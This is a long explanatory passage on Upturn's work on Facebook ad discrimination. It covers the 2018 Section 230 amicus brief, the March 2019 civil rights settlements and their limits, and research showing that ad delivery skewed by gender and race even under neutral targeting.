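# Upturn on Facebook's 2019 civil rights settlements and civil rights audit

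## What had Upturn told Facebook and the courts before the 2019 settlements?

Facebook, whose parent company was renamed Meta in 2021, makes nearly all its money by showing ads to selected users. In March 2019 it settled five legal actions that accused it of enabling discrimination in ads for housing, jobs and credit, and agreed to restrict how advertisers target such ads. Upturn, a Washington nonprofit that works on technology and civil rights, was not a party to any of these actions, but four months before the settlements it had told a federal court that Facebook itself decides who sees an ad, and that this decision can discriminate regardless of what the advertiser asks for.

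David Robinson and Harlan Yu founded Upturn in 2011 as a consulting firm, and it became a nonprofit in 2017. Aaron Rieke, Logan Koepke and Miranda Bogen wrote the court brief, which they summarize in *Section 230 should not fully immunize Facebook’s Ad Platform*. Rieke was a managing director by July 2019, according to InfluenceWatch's *Upturn Inc*. By 2023 Bogen was a policy manager at Meta and the first-named author of the company's long account of its ad system.

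### The 2016 advice

The dispute began with the targeting options Facebook offered advertisers. On October 28, 2016, ProPublica reported in *Facebook Lets Advertisers Exclude Users by Race* that it had bought an ad in Facebook's housing categories that targeted people looking for a home but excluded users Facebook had assigned a Black, Asian-American or Hispanic "ethnic affinity". Facebook approved the ad 15 minutes later. ProPublica clarified that the ad was not for housing itself. Facebook replied that its policies forbade using these options to discriminate, and that "ethnic affinity" was not race because it was based on the pages and posts a user had liked. That makes the category a proxy, which is a data point that is not a protected trait but predicts one.

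The Fair Housing Act of 1968 bans publishing housing ads that indicate a preference based on race, color, religion, sex, disability, family status or national origin. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 has a similar rule for job ads, and the Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967 adds age. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 covers lending. Lawyers call the groups these laws protect "protected classes".

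According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Facebook (Onuoha v. Facebook)*, three people who had used Facebook to look for housing or work filed a class action in California six days after the report. The following week, Facebook's head of US public policy, Erin Egan (2016), wrote in *Improving Enforcement and Promoting Diversity* that the company would build tools to detect ads for housing, employment and credit and switch off ethnic affinity targeting for them.

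Upturn said in a footnote to its *Motion for Administrative Relief for Leave to File Brief as Amicus Curiae* (2018) that it had urged Facebook in 2016 to start classifying housing, credit and employment ads automatically, so that the company could adopt and enforce new policies for them. Egan thanked seven organizations, including Upturn, for a "constructive dialogue", but did not say who had proposed what. Facebook therefore confirms that Upturn took part in the talks, but the details of the advice come from Upturn's own account.

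Facebook applied the idea only to the advertiser's side of the transaction. Its own side was where Upturn went next.

### Targeting, delivery and the auction

Advertisers on Facebook choose which users are eligible to see an ad (targeting), and Facebook then chooses which of those users see it (delivery).

Meta's *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023), the paper on which Bogen is first author, sets out the steps. The advertiser picks a business objective, such as visits to a website. It then picks an audience, by broad traits like age, gender and location, by interests and behavior, or from information it already holds about its customers, and it uploads the ad. From then on the ad competes. Each time a user scrolls toward an empty ad slot, the system gathers the ads whose audiences include that user and runs an auction among them. The winner is the ad with the greatest "total value":

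total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate, with ad quality taken into account

The bid is what the advertiser will pay for the action it wants. The estimated action rate is a machine-learning prediction of how likely the user is to take that action. Ad quality is a score based on factors such as how often people hide the ad.

The middle term is the one that matters for discrimination, as an invented example shows. Suppose an employer advertises a job to all adults and bids $10 per click. On a given day there are 10,000 chances to show the ad to men and 10,000 to show it to women. The budget is ample and quality makes no difference. The system predicts that 3% of men and 1% of women will click, so showing the ad is worth $0.30 for a man and $0.10 for a woman. The best rival ad is worth between $0 and $0.40, with every amount equally likely. The job ad therefore wins three quarters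 of the auctions for men and one quarter of those for women. It is shown 7,500 times to men and 2,500 times to women, although both were equally eligible.

The table adds two variations, also invented. Rival values are again spread evenly over the range.

| Invented case | Predicted click rate (men / women) | Value of job ad (men / women) | Value of best rival ad | Showings (men / women) | Men's share |
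|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide gap in predictions | 3% / 1% | $0.30 / $0.10 | $0 to $0.40 | 7,500 / 2,500 | 75% |
| Narrow gap, close competition | 2% / 1.6% | $0.20 / $0.16 | $0.15 to $0.20 | 10,000 / 2,000 | 83% |
| No gap, costlier competition for women | 2% / 2% | $0.20 / $0.20 | men $0 to $0.40; women $0 to $0.80 | 5,000 / 2,500 | 67% |

A small difference in predictions can thus produce a larger skew than a big one if the competition is tight enough. Skew can also appear when predictions don't differ, if other advertisers pay more to reach women. Meta concedes more generally that, even with neutral-seeming targeting, "competitive dynamics" or differences in people's interests could affect who sees an ad.

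### The brief of November 2018

By the fall of 2018 Facebook had asked Edward Davila, the judge in *Onuoha*, to dismiss the case under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which bars treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of material that someone else provided. Facebook argued that advertisers were "wholly responsible for deciding where, how, and when to publish their ads". It described its own products as neutral tools, comparable to drop-down menus or keyword suggestions, which an advertiser could use well or badly. The defense had real support, since courts had often protected services whose tools other people misused, and an advertiser on Facebook did have to choose to exclude someone.

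On November 16, 2018, Upturn asked to file a brief as amicus curiae, an outsider offering the court information. The brief addressed only the Fair Housing Act claim and focused on two things Facebook itself does. It left out the exclusion menus that ProPublica had exposed because the plaintiffs had covered those at length.

One was the Lookalike Audience, which Facebook builds to resemble a list of people supplied by the advertiser. Upturn explained that the advertiser uploads a "source audience", such as customers' phone numbers or email addresses, and Facebook finds the matching accounts. Its algorithms then identify what those users have in common, using demographics, interests, behavior on the site and other data, most of which the advertiser never sees. Facebook compiles a list of new users who share those qualities. From 100 mostly white parents, Upturn wrote, Facebook could produce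 an audience of hundreds of thousands of people, most of them white parents. This could happen even if no user had stated a race, because Facebook's data contain many strong proxies for it. The advertiser might not have wanted this result and would have had little means of noticing it.

Section 230 does not protect a service for content that it creates or develops, even in part. Upturn relied on a 2008 ruling in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, denied immunity to Roommates.com, a site for finding people to share a home. The site had required users to disclose traits such as sex and family status and then steered listings by their answers. Upturn argued that Facebook likewise makes each Lookalike Audience, and that an audience that excludes people by protected traits contributes to a violation of housing law. The argument's weak point is that a list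 of recipients that no user ever reads is an odd thing to call content, even if Facebook plainly compiled it.

Upturn made a separate argument about ad delivery. The text of a housing ad may be lawful, so any violation would lie in steering the ad away from a protected group, which Facebook does itself. Upturn had to distinguish *Dyroff*, a decision that protected a website whose algorithms had steered users toward unlawful content. It answered that the harm in *Dyroff* came from what other people had posted, whereas the wording of the housing ad was irrelevant. Upturn also argued that even if the court did regard Facebook as a publisher, steering by protected traits was the conduct for which Roommates.com had lost its immunity.

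The dispute depends on whether choosing the audience for someone else's message is part of publishing it. Facebook argued in a later case that using an algorithm to choose which third-party content to show to which users is "a protected function". That argument has some force, since editors and broadcasters choose audiences all the time, but a newspaper does not ordinarily give different readers different classified pages based on a prediction about each of them. The Justice Department had taken a position close to Upturn's that August, writing in a parallel suit by fair housing groups that "unlawful discrimination can occur through the choice of who receives an ad".

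### The bus driver ad

Upturn also reported a test in which it ran an ad for a bus driver job from June 11 to June 16, 2018, aimed at every US Facebook user over 18, more than 200 million people. Facebook showed the ad to about 10,200 of them, 80% of whom were men. Upturn wrote that "this is exactly how Facebook's ad delivery system is designed to work."

Upturn had not targeted by gender, so the skew arose after targeting was over. Chance is not a plausible explanation, because if Facebook had drawn 10,200 people at random from an evenly divided audience, the share of men would almost never have been more than a percentage point or two from 50%. The result therefore contradicts the claim that advertisers alone decide who sees their ads.

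The bus driver ad is not enough to establish what caused the skew. Upturn reported no comparison ad run at the same time with the same budget, so the 80% could reflect a prediction that men would be more interested, early clicks by men, rival advertisers paying more for women that week, or more men being online. One job ad also provides no evidence about race or about housing, the subject of the brief. Upturn relied on better evidence for the mechanism, an old help page where Facebook told advertisers that it would "automatically spend more of your budget on the men" if results cost less from men than from women. This is Facebook's own description of delivery responding to sex, and it probably carries more weight than the bus driver ad.

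Upturn went too far when it wrote in the brief that advertisers "have no meaningful control" over delivery. In 2018, an employer who knew about the skew could have bought one ad for men and another for women, with the same budget for each. Few employers would have known to do this, and the settlements soon removed the option for housing, job and credit ads by ending gender targeting.

### What became of the argument

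The March 2019 settlement ended *Onuoha* with the Section 230 question undecided, and Upturn continued to make its argument in other cases. In *Opiotennione v. Facebook*, a case about ads for financial services, it argued the point under California and District of Columbia law, as Rieke, Duarte and Koepke summarize. In a brief for a California trial court, Upturn (2021) supported Samantha Liapes, a 48-year-old woman who alleged that Facebook had withheld insurance ads from her because of her age and gender. By then Upturn could cite paired-ad experiments that its staff had run with university researchers, instead of the single bus driver ad. The trial court ruled for Facebook, and Upturn filed a joint brief on appeal with the American Civil Liberties Union and the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law.

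The appeal succeeded. In *Liapes v. Facebook, Inc.* (2023), three judges of the California Court of Appeal held that Section 230 did not bar the claims as Liapes had pleaded them. Following *Roommates*, they reasoned that Facebook was "more akin to a content developer" because it makes users disclose their age and gender, builds Lookalike Audiences from those traits, and uses them to deliver ads even when the advertiser excludes nobody. The California Supreme Court declined to review the decision, according to Outten & Golden, a law firm on Liapes's side.

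The ruling was a limited win for Upturn's position. At that stage a court must assume that the plaintiff's facts are true, so the judges made no finding about how Facebook's algorithm works. The California statute also covers only intentional discrimination, not disparate impact, which is an unequal effect on a protected class from a practice that does not mention the class. Liapes met that requirement by alleging that Facebook's tools expressly use age and gender. A claim would be harder to make against an algorithm that never receives either trait but reproduces the skew through proxies, the possibility Upturn had stressed in 2018. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE, 2023) objected to the ruling, arguing that with so many advertisers, users and auctions, some correlation between ad delivery and protected traits is likely inevitable even when nobody means to exclude anyone.

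## What did the March 2019 settlements change, and what did they leave alone?

On March 19, 2019, Facebook settled three lawsuits and two complaints to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces job discrimination law. The ACLU's *Summary of Settlements Between Civil Rights Advocates and Facebook* (2019), a joint statement by Facebook and the people who had brought the actions, lists the practices challenged: targeting by sex, by age and by interests linked to protected classes, targeting within small areas, and the Lookalike tool. It does not list ad delivery, which Upturn had raised four months earlier.

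| Action | Where and when it began | Who brought it | Alleged discrimination | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Mobley* (also called *Onuoha*) | Federal court in California, November 2016 | People of color | Race and national origin, in housing, job and credit ads | Share of nearly $3 million |
| *Riddick* | State court in California, November 2016 | Individual users | Many protected traits, in various kinds of ads | None announced |
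| *Communications Workers of America* | EEOC, January 2018 | The union of that name (CWA) and older workers | Age, in job ads | Share of nearly $3 million |
| *National Fair Housing Alliance* | Federal court in New York, March 2018 | The Alliance (NFHA) and three regional housing groups | Race, national origin, sex, family status and disability, in housing ads | $1.95 million, plus $500,000 in ad credit |
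| *Spees* | EEOC, September 2018 | Several women and CWA | Sex, in job ads | Share of nearly $3 million |

The figure of nearly $3 million comes from the ACLU's *Facebook Agrees to Sweeping Reforms to Curb Discriminatory Ad Targeting Practices* (2019), which leaves out *Riddick*. ProPublica put the total for all five at about $5 million, mostly for legal costs, so any payment in *Riddick* was probably small. Facebook took in almost $17 billion in the last quarter of 2018, according to the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Facebook Settlement* (2019), which makes $5 million less than an hour's revenue. Facebook admitted no wrongdoing, and the value of the settlements lay in the changes it agreed to make.

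### The limits on targeting

The most detailed public terms are in National Fair Housing Alliance and Facebook's *Settlement Agreement and Release* (2019) and its attachment, Exhibit A. Facebook agreed to create a separate route for buying housing, employment and credit ads, which the parties called "HEC" ads and Facebook soon labeled the "special ad category". It had until September 30, 2019, to build this route into Ads Manager, its main page for buying ads, and until December 31 to apply equally strict limits in all its other buying tools. The limits were:

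- Advertisers could not target by age, gender or zip code.
- Any area they chose had to extend at least 15 miles from an address or the center of a city, which makes a circle of about 700 square miles. For housing ads, the parties could agree to change the distance if it proved irrelevant to racial segregation or ineffective against it.
- Advertisers could use categories based on interests, behavior or demographics only to include people, never to exclude them. Facebook had to withdraw any category whose name described a protected class or appeared to be associated with one.

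The parties defined protected classes more broadly than federal law does, adding traits such as political affiliation, personal appearance and lawful source of income. ProPublica reported that interest categories for these ads would fall from several thousand to a few hundred, and that generic ones like "apartment" and "job interview" would remain.

The formal change on race was smaller than it looked. In *Doing More to Protect Against Discrimination in Housing, Employment and Credit Advertising*, Facebook's chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, wrote that "multicultural affinity" targeting, the successor to the ethnic affinity categories, would "continue to be unavailable" for housing, employment and credit ads. Facebook did reverse its position on age-based targeting of job ads, which its vice president of ads, Rob Goldman, had called "an accepted industry practice" in December 2017.

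The rule on interest categories has a weakness, because Exhibit A applies it to a category's name. If 90% of the people interested in a certain radio station were white, the category would be an excellent proxy for race, but it would pass as long as nothing in the station's name suggested race. NFHA could review new categories and object to them, but Exhibit A gave it no veto.

Facebook also had to change the Lookalike tool for special category ads. The tool could still use four fields from a user's profile: country, region, profession and field of study. It could not use age, gender, relationship status, religious views, school, political views, zip code, the "interested in" field or membership in Facebook groups. It could still use other behavior, including the pages and apps people used and their visits to outside websites that carried Facebook's tracking code, so many proxies for the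 excluded information remained. Facebook called the new version a Special Ad Audience and withdrew it in 2022. Writing for the company in *Updating Special Ad Audiences for housing, employment, credit advertisers*, Cormican (2022) described it as "an early way to address concerns".

Advertisers had to certify that they would obey anti-discrimination law. Facebook also had to open a page by the end of 2019 where anyone could search current housing ads, including ads aimed at other people. This was the only term that could help people if the delivery system had not shown them an ad, provided they knew to look there. Facebook later volunteered to do the same for job and credit ads (Bajak 2019).

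### Housing, jobs and credit

Exhibit A covers housing, job and credit ads, but Facebook's agreement with NFHA and its three partners explicitly binds it to those groups only on housing ads, including ads for credit that also counts as housing, such as mortgages. The federal court in New York approved the agreement on March 29, 2019, and kept the power to enforce it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *National Fair Housing Alliance v. Facebook*.

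For jobs and credit, Facebook's promises rest on its settlements in the other actions. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Communications Workers of America v. Facebook* describes that settlement as a private agreement and provides only the joint summary of its terms. There is still good evidence that the targeting terms were the same as in the housing case. The ACLU's *Exhibit A Programmatic Relief* matches the exhibit in that case, and in September 2019 the ACLU's *In Historic Decision on Digital Bias, EEOC Finds Employers Violated Federal Law* cited it for the terms that the ACLU, CWA and the law firm Outten & Golden had reached with Facebook. The joint summary also applies the limits to housing, job and credit ads. The rest of those contracts remains private, including what the workers and consumers gave up in return.

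### Ads that got around the limits

Facebook built the new route on time. The company began offering it in June 2019 and required it in Ads Manager from August 26, as Abrams (2019) told developers in *Marketing API Updates for Special Ads Category*. According to Meta's *Special Ad Category*, the limits have applied to new and edited campaigns in every buying tool since December 4, 2019. Campaigns already running had until February 11, 2020 to comply.

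The new route restricted only the ads that went through it. Facebook asked advertisers to declare housing, job and credit ads, and it promised to find undeclared ones with software and human reviewers before approving them. In November 2019 ProPublica tested this by buying dozens of undeclared housing and job ads. Facebook's software rejected a few, including one with the line "Are you the right gentleman for the job?" It let most of them through, even when the text included "We're hiring" or "Rent this home". Some of the job ads targeted only men under 40. One housing ad targeted only married people aged 25 to 45 who were interested in parenting school-aged children or preteens. The ads began running within minutes, and ProPublica later removed them.

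Facebook spokesman Joe Osborne replied that the company had not closely monitored how people bought such ads until December 4, and that its protections would have caught ProPublica's ads after that date. ProPublica said the settlement set no date for rerouting misplaced ads. That reading may be too generous to Facebook, since Exhibit A calls for identifying the ads "in conjunction with" the targeting limits, which were due in Ads Manager by September 30. But a missed ad was not necessarily a breach, because the parties accepted in writing that the software would make mistakes, and Facebook promised only "commercially reasonable efforts" to make it more accurate.

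ProPublica's purchases show that the limits were easy to evade that November, but not how many real advertisers evaded them. At least one probably did, because a California plumbing company's recruitment ad of November 4 reached only men, which ProPublica said should be impossible without targeting by gender.

Stricter policing did not catch every prohibited ad. In May 2020, five months after Facebook had tightened its checks, a Wisconsin agency called Tenderness Health Care advertised for personal care workers. The Markup found that the agency had asked Facebook to exclude people over 54 and to show the ad to users with "African American multicultural affinity". Facebook had already barred both kinds of targeting for job ads. It removed the ad when The Markup asked about it, but would not explain how the ad had got through. A week later it announced that it was abolishing the multicultural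 affinity categories for all advertisers. One ad doesn't show how often the checks failed, but in this case they missed a plain job ad that used a forbidden racial category.

### What Facebook promised on delivery

Better enforcement would have made the targeting limits work as written, but it would not have affected which eligible users Facebook chose to show an ad. The agreement with NFHA addresses that choice in only two places.

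In Section VII of Exhibit A, headed "Algorithmic Fairness", Facebook promised to work with academics, civil rights advocates and others to study "the potential for unintended bias in algorithmic modeling". It also agreed to report its progress at its meetings with the plaintiffs, hear their recommendations, and consider "whether to implement any feasible reforms". In the other passage, part of the clause on verifying compliance, Facebook agreed to study how the modified Lookalike tool affected the delivery of special category ads by gender, and to discuss the study and possible changes to the tool.

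Facebook had to study, discuss and consider, but neither passage required it to change how it delivered ads. It could have found a severe skew, told NFHA, declined every recommendation and still complied. The specific study covered only gender and one targeting tool. An ad aimed at all adults, like Upturn's bus driver ad, would have fallen outside that study and been covered only by the general promise in Section VII. Facebook did not accept a binding duty to change how it delivered housing ads until its 2022 settlement with the Department of Justice.

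Some of the plaintiffs' descriptions of the settlements went further than the text. NFHA said publicly that Facebook had committed to the listed changes "and others if civil rights groups believe they are warranted", but Facebook had agreed only to consider other changes. The ACLU (2019) said the settlement required Facebook "to study and report on algorithmic bias", which is accurate if "report" means telling the plaintiffs in a meeting. Facebook had no duty to publish anything, as plaintiffs later confirmed to ProPublica, and either side could mark what it shared as confidential. In 2020 The Markup reported that researchers and activists were frustrated that no findings had appeared.

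The monitoring terms had the same limits. For three years, Facebook had to meet with NFHA every six months and send a progress report at least 15 days before each meeting. It had to provide information confirming which targeting tools were available, "not how those audience selection tools are used". The plaintiffs could place test ads only if they took steps to keep them from reaching users, for example by scheduling the ads two weeks ahead and then canceling them. Such a test can show whether a forbidden targeting option is still available, but not how Facebook delivers ads, because the test ad is never delivered.

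If a hospital uploads a list of its nurses and asks for a Special Ad Audience, Facebook must ignore age and gender while it compiles that audience. Once the ad enters the auction, nothing in Exhibit A restricts the data Facebook may use to predict who will respond. The settlement is commonly misunderstood as stronger than this. ProPublica wrote in December 2019 that the new portal "restricts Facebook's algorithm from considering gender and age when finding audiences". That is true of the algorithm that builds Special Ad Audiences, which the same article goes on to describe correctly, but not of the delivery algorithm.

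The plaintiffs had reasons to accept these terms. Their complaints were about targeting, and there was little public evidence on delivery in March 2019. Facebook had also asked the courts to dismiss the cases under Section 230, and a ruling in its favor could have left them with nothing. By settling, they won firm limits on targeting, with deadlines that same year, and at least got delivery onto the agenda of regular meetings.

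### What the housing groups gave up

In exchange, NFHA and its three partners released Facebook from all claims "arising out of or relating to Audience Selection Tools". The release covered claims the groups did not yet know about and ran to the end of the three-year term. They also promised not to bring such claims before any court or agency, though they could still sue to enforce the agreement.

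Whether the housing groups could still have sued over delivery depends on that phrase. The agreement defines the tools as those "by which advertisers select the potential audience for advertisements". Read literally, this excludes delivery, which happens after advertisers select the audience. The verification clause supports this reading because it distinguishes the Lookalike tool from the ad delivery it might affect. On this reading, the housing groups could still have sued over a broadly targeted apartment ad that Facebook showed mostly to white users.

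Facebook could reasonably have answered that "relating to" is a broad phrase and that delivery always takes place within an audience an advertiser has chosen with these tools. The groups would have had a much harder time suing over a Special Ad Audience that reproduced the racial makeup of its source list, because a tool for building audiences clearly fits the definition. This is an interpretation of the contract's wording, not a court ruling.

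The release did not protect advertisers. CWA and individual workers kept their EEOC charges against more than 70 employers, and by September 2019 the agency had found reasonable cause to believe that seven, including Capital One, had broken the law with job ads that excluded older workers, women or both. The release also bound only those who signed it, and the Department of Housing and Urban Development charged Facebook with housing discrimination on March 28, nine days after the settlements.

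## How did Upturn respond to the settlements, and what did its tests show?

Upturn welcomed the limits on targeting but said that Facebook still had to address its own role in choosing who sees an ad. Aaron Rieke made this argument in an *Atlantic* article written with Corrine Yu of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of more than 200 organizations. The Leadership Conference (2019) announced the article on April 15, four weeks after the settlements.

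Yu and Rieke called the new limits "a meaningful victory" and welcomed Facebook's promise to study bias in ad delivery. But they warned that discrimination could "quietly creep back in" when Facebook decides which users in an advertiser's target audience see the ad. On its website, Upturn highlights their demands that Facebook "redouble its efforts to address all facets of potential discrimination" and publish demographic totals for the people who saw its ads. They counted the civil rights audit Facebook commissioned among the company's "small steps".

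Pauline Kim, a professor of employment law, shared Upturn's concern about ad delivery. On the day of the settlements, she told the *New York Times* that it was "within the realm of possibility" that Facebook's algorithms would come to show a job ad mostly to men if men were more likely to click on it (Scheiber and Isaac, 2019, *Facebook Halts Ad Targeting Cited in Bias Complaints*). Two weeks later, Upturn staff and university researchers published evidence that delivery did skew in this way, and that the skew could begin as soon as an ad started running.

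Facebook has since withdrawn Special Ad Audiences and changed how it delivers housing, job and credit ads, so the results below describe its 2019 system.

### The delivery experiments of April 2019

Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) released *Discrimination through optimization* on April 3. Three of the six authors worked at Northeastern University, one worked at the University of Southern California, and the other two were Bogen and Rieke. Early tests by Hannah Masuga, an Upturn graduate fellow, had inspired the project. Facebook responded to the charge from the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) by saying the agency had "no evidence" that Facebook's delivery system discriminated.

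The team spent more than $8,500 on hundreds of ads. They ran these ads in sets, unlike Upturn's bus driver ad. The ads in each set ran at the same time with the same targeting, and in most sets they differed in only one feature. If Facebook showed two ads from one of those sets to different groups of people, that feature was the likely cause.

One such feature was the budget. The team ran the same ad at daily budgets from $1 to $50. At the lowest budgets, more than 55% of the people it reached were men, and at the highest, fewer than 45% were. This is probably because other advertisers pay more to reach women, so an ad with a small budget loses more of those auctions.

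The content of the ad made a much bigger difference. A bodybuilding ad reached an audience that was more than 75% male on average, and a cosmetics ad reached one that was more than 90% female, although the team had targeted both ads at adults of any gender. To find out which part was responsible, the team stripped both ads down to a bare link and then put the parts back. With only the link, the bodybuilding ad's audience was 48% male and the cosmetics ad's was 40% male. Adding the headline or the text changed little, but adding the picture brought back the skew.

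That left open whether users' clicks had caused the skew or Facebook's advance predictions had. Six and a half hours into one run, the team swapped the pictures in the two ads. Within an hour the audiences had switched too, though men and women were clicking at about the same rates as before. The team then made pictures 98% transparent, so that people saw a white square but a computer could still read the image. Among all US users, ads with stereotypically masculine pictures reached audiences about 58% male, and ads with stereotypically feminine ones reached audiences about 44% male. The invisible pictures skewed delivery about as much as the visible ones. Since viewers couldn't tell the white squares apart, Facebook's software had almost certainly classified the pictures and chosen viewers accordingly.

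Race was harder to measure because Facebook tells advertisers the age, gender and location of the people they reach, but not their race. The team used location as a stand-in for race, relying on North Carolina's public voter records, which list names, addresses and self-reported race. From these records it built an audience whose white members all lived in one group of media markets, including Raleigh–Durham, and whose Black members all lived in another, including Charlotte. If Facebook reported showing the ad to someone in Charlotte, the team counted a Black viewer. About 10% of the showings were outside these markets and couldn't be used to infer race. The first version of the paper mistakenly gave this figure as 40% to 50%, which the authors soon corrected.

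The team used this audience to test ads for 11 kinds of job, each with five different pictures. All 55 ads ran for 24 hours with the same targeting and bidding strategy, and each linked to real job listings.

| Job advertised | Gender of audience | Estimated race of audience |
|---|---|---|
| Lumber industry | 90% men | 72% white |
| Supermarket cashier | 85% women | – |
| Taxi driver | – | 75% Black |
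| Janitor | more than 65% women | more than 75% Black |

*A dash marks a figure that Ali and colleagues give only in a chart.*

Competition from other advertisers can't explain these differences, because all the job ads were competing for the same people at the same time. The gender figures are reliable because Facebook reported them directly, but the racial figures are less certain. If people around Charlotte, whatever their race, were more interested in taxi work than people around Raleigh, the method would count that as a racial skew. Such a regional difference could explain some of the gap between 72% white and 75% Black, but is unlikely to explain all of it.

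For housing ads, the team addressed this problem by running every ad twice, the second time with the two groups of markets reversed. The audience was an estimated 27% white for luxury rentals and 49% white for cheap houses for sale. That skew is substantial, but smaller than in the April version of the paper, in which houses for sale reached audiences that were 75% white. The Intercept quoted that version, and Yu and Rieke repeated the 75% figure in *The Atlantic*. In the version accepted for publication that September, none of the four types of housing ad reached a white majority.

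### What followed for the settlements

Ali and colleagues concluded that limits on targeting, including the ones Facebook had just agreed to, "will not address discrimination arising from ad delivery". They thought the limits might make delivery more important, because an advertiser who can't pick a narrow audience has to accept a broad one, which gives Facebook more say in who sees the ad. Their data fit this idea, since masculine and feminine pictures produced a gap of about 4 percentage points when Facebook chose among several hundred thousand people and about 14 points when it chose among all US users. The team did not study whether advertisers broadened their audiences after the settlements, so this part of the argument was a prediction.

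An ad for a list of country albums reached an audience that was 80% white, and one for hip-hop albums reached an audience that was 13% white. The researchers accepted that these skews might be the system showing people relevant ads, as intended, but objected to the same process when it decides who hears about a job or a home. Their tests showed that Facebook's system could produce large skews from neutral targeting, but they stressed that they had measured only their own ads and could not say how Facebook delivers housing or job ads in general.

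The case for delivery optimization is that people see ads they care about and advertisers don't pay to reach uninterested viewers. If fewer women click on ads for lumber jobs, showing those ads mostly to men wastes less time. But a particular woman who isn't shown the ad may well want the job, and she will never learn that she missed it. The Intercept added that the process can reinforce itself, since women may click on ads for secretarial work partly because those are the ads they get.

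Ali and colleagues argued that Facebook differed from print, where advertisers had long chosen their audiences by picking one magazine over another. In print, an advertiser who wanted a broad audience could buy a newspaper ad and be sure of reaching one, and a reader could always pick up a magazine meant for someone else. Facebook users had no comparable way to find the ads they were missing. The settlement's public page of housing ads, then still months away, would meet part of this objection.

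The authors suggested several remedies. Facebook could switch off optimization for these ads and show them to a random sample of the eligible audience, or move them to a separate listings page that users search themselves. It could also let advertisers request a particular demographic balance where lawful, or keep optimizing within a fairness constraint. The budget experiment suggests that random sampling would not be enough if the ads still had to win auctions, because women would still cost more to reach.

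Facebook did not dispute the findings in its public reply. It said its changes to targeting were "only a first step", that it had been looking at its delivery system with outside experts, and that it was "exploring more changes". Facebook asked the team to label the racial figures in the team's charts as estimates, and the team agreed.

### Testing the remedy itself

The April experiments predated the new route for buying housing, job and credit ads. In December 2019, Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019) tested one of its main features, the Special Ad Audience, in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*. Rieke was again a co-author, with four researchers from Northeastern. They gave the same source lists to the old Lookalike tool and the new one, and compared the resulting audiences.

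Removing gender from the tool's inputs barely changed the outcome. When Upturn used a list of 10,000 women, 96% of the people who saw the ad were women with the Lookalike tool, and 91% were with the Special Ad Audience tool. With lists of men, more than 99% of viewers were men with Lookalike and more than 95% were with Special Ad Audience. Age followed the same pattern. With a list of people aged 18 to 24, the average age of viewers was about 22 under both tools.

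The researchers then simulated an employer looking for people like its current staff, using Facebook as the employer. They generated every possible @fb.com email address with two to five letters before the @, more than 12 million, and Facebook matched about 11,000 of them to accounts. For comparison, they made a second list of about 11,000 random Americans. They used each list to create a Special Ad Audience and ran the same general job ad to both audiences.

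| Source list | Men | Men aged 25 to 34 | People in California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook employees | 88% | 48% | 47% |
| Random Americans | 54% | 15% | 2% |

The settlement let the tool use a person's region, so the concentration in California was allowed. The tool was not supposed to use gender or age, yet its audience was more male than even Facebook's technical staff, which ProPublica put at 77% men. An employer who chose the tool to comply with the law could end up advertising mainly to young men. Sapiezynski and colleagues warned that such an employer might unknowingly be breaking the law.

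For race, they built audiences from 10,000 Black voters and from 10,000 white voters in North Carolina. They then checked how many people from much larger lists of Black and white voters were in each audience. To do this, they excluded a list and noted how much Facebook's estimate of the audience's size fell.

| Source list | Tool | Share of large Black list included | Share of large white list included |
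|---|---|---|---|
| Black voters | Lookalike | 61.0% | 16.0% |
| Black voters | Special Ad | 62.3% | 12.3% |
| White voters | Lookalike | 16.9% | 42.0% |
| White voters | Special Ad | 10.4% | 35.8% |

For audiences built from Black voters, the gap between the two shares grew from 45 points with the old tool to 50 with the new one. For those built from white voters, it stayed at about 25. These results don't support Sapiezynski and colleagues' description of the new tool as perhaps slightly less biased, though it did do slightly better when they repeated the test with 20 lists of each race. The figures also cover only a small part of each audience, because most members did not appear in the voter lists and their race was unknown. The researchers called the racial results suggestive, not conclusive. The evidence on gender and age is much stronger.

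### Why removing the fields did so little

The tool could still use many proxies for age and gender, and an invented example shows how quickly even weak ones add up. Suppose a site has equal numbers of men and women, and 3% of the men and 2% of the women like a certain page. Someone who likes it is a man with odds of 3 to 2, or 60%, which makes the page a poor proxy. Now take a user who likes ten such pages, and assume that among people of the same sex, liking one page has no bearing on liking another. The odds multiply:

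(3/2)¹⁰ ≈ 58 to 1

That user is 98% likely to be a man, although no single page is strong evidence of gender. If most people on the source list are men, the users whose likes most resemble theirs will mostly be men too, even if the tool never infers anyone's gender.

The same arithmetic is a problem for a rule that HUD proposed in August 2019. The rule would have let a landlord or lender accused of disparate impact defend an algorithm by showing that its inputs were not close proxies for a protected class and that it predicted something legitimate, such as credit risk. None of the ten pages is a close proxy, so the algorithm in the example could meet the first condition. Sapiezynski and colleagues called the approach flawed and cited their results as evidence. Yu and Rieke had complained in April that HUD was weakening the disparate impact doctrine while pursuing a case against Facebook that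 might depend on it.

Facebook could still deliver ads unevenly when the target audience was balanced. The team advertised different jobs to the Special Ad Audience built from random Americans. Women made up 72% of the people reached by an ad for supermarket work, and most of these women were 35 or older. Men made up 66% of those reached by an ad for jobs in artificial intelligence, and nearly all of them were under 35. The skew that Ali and colleagues had found in April persisted with Special Ad Audiences.

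### Real advertisers and the replies

ProPublica, which had helped to design the study, also looked for the effect in real ads. On November 4, 2019, Dolese Bros., a construction supplier in Oklahoma, used the new route to advertise for truck drivers. The company said it had no gender preference. More than 20,000 people saw the ad, and 87% of them were men. Dolese had chosen interest categories suited to the work and its video featured a male driver, so it is impossible to tell how much of the skew came from targeting rather than delivery. The Muslim Public Affairs Council ran an ad for a student program in Washington with both young men and young women in the video. Facebook showed it to an audience that was 73% male, although more women than men apply to the program. ProPublica picked these cases because they were lopsided, so they show that the problem extended beyond the researchers' own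 ads but not how common it was.

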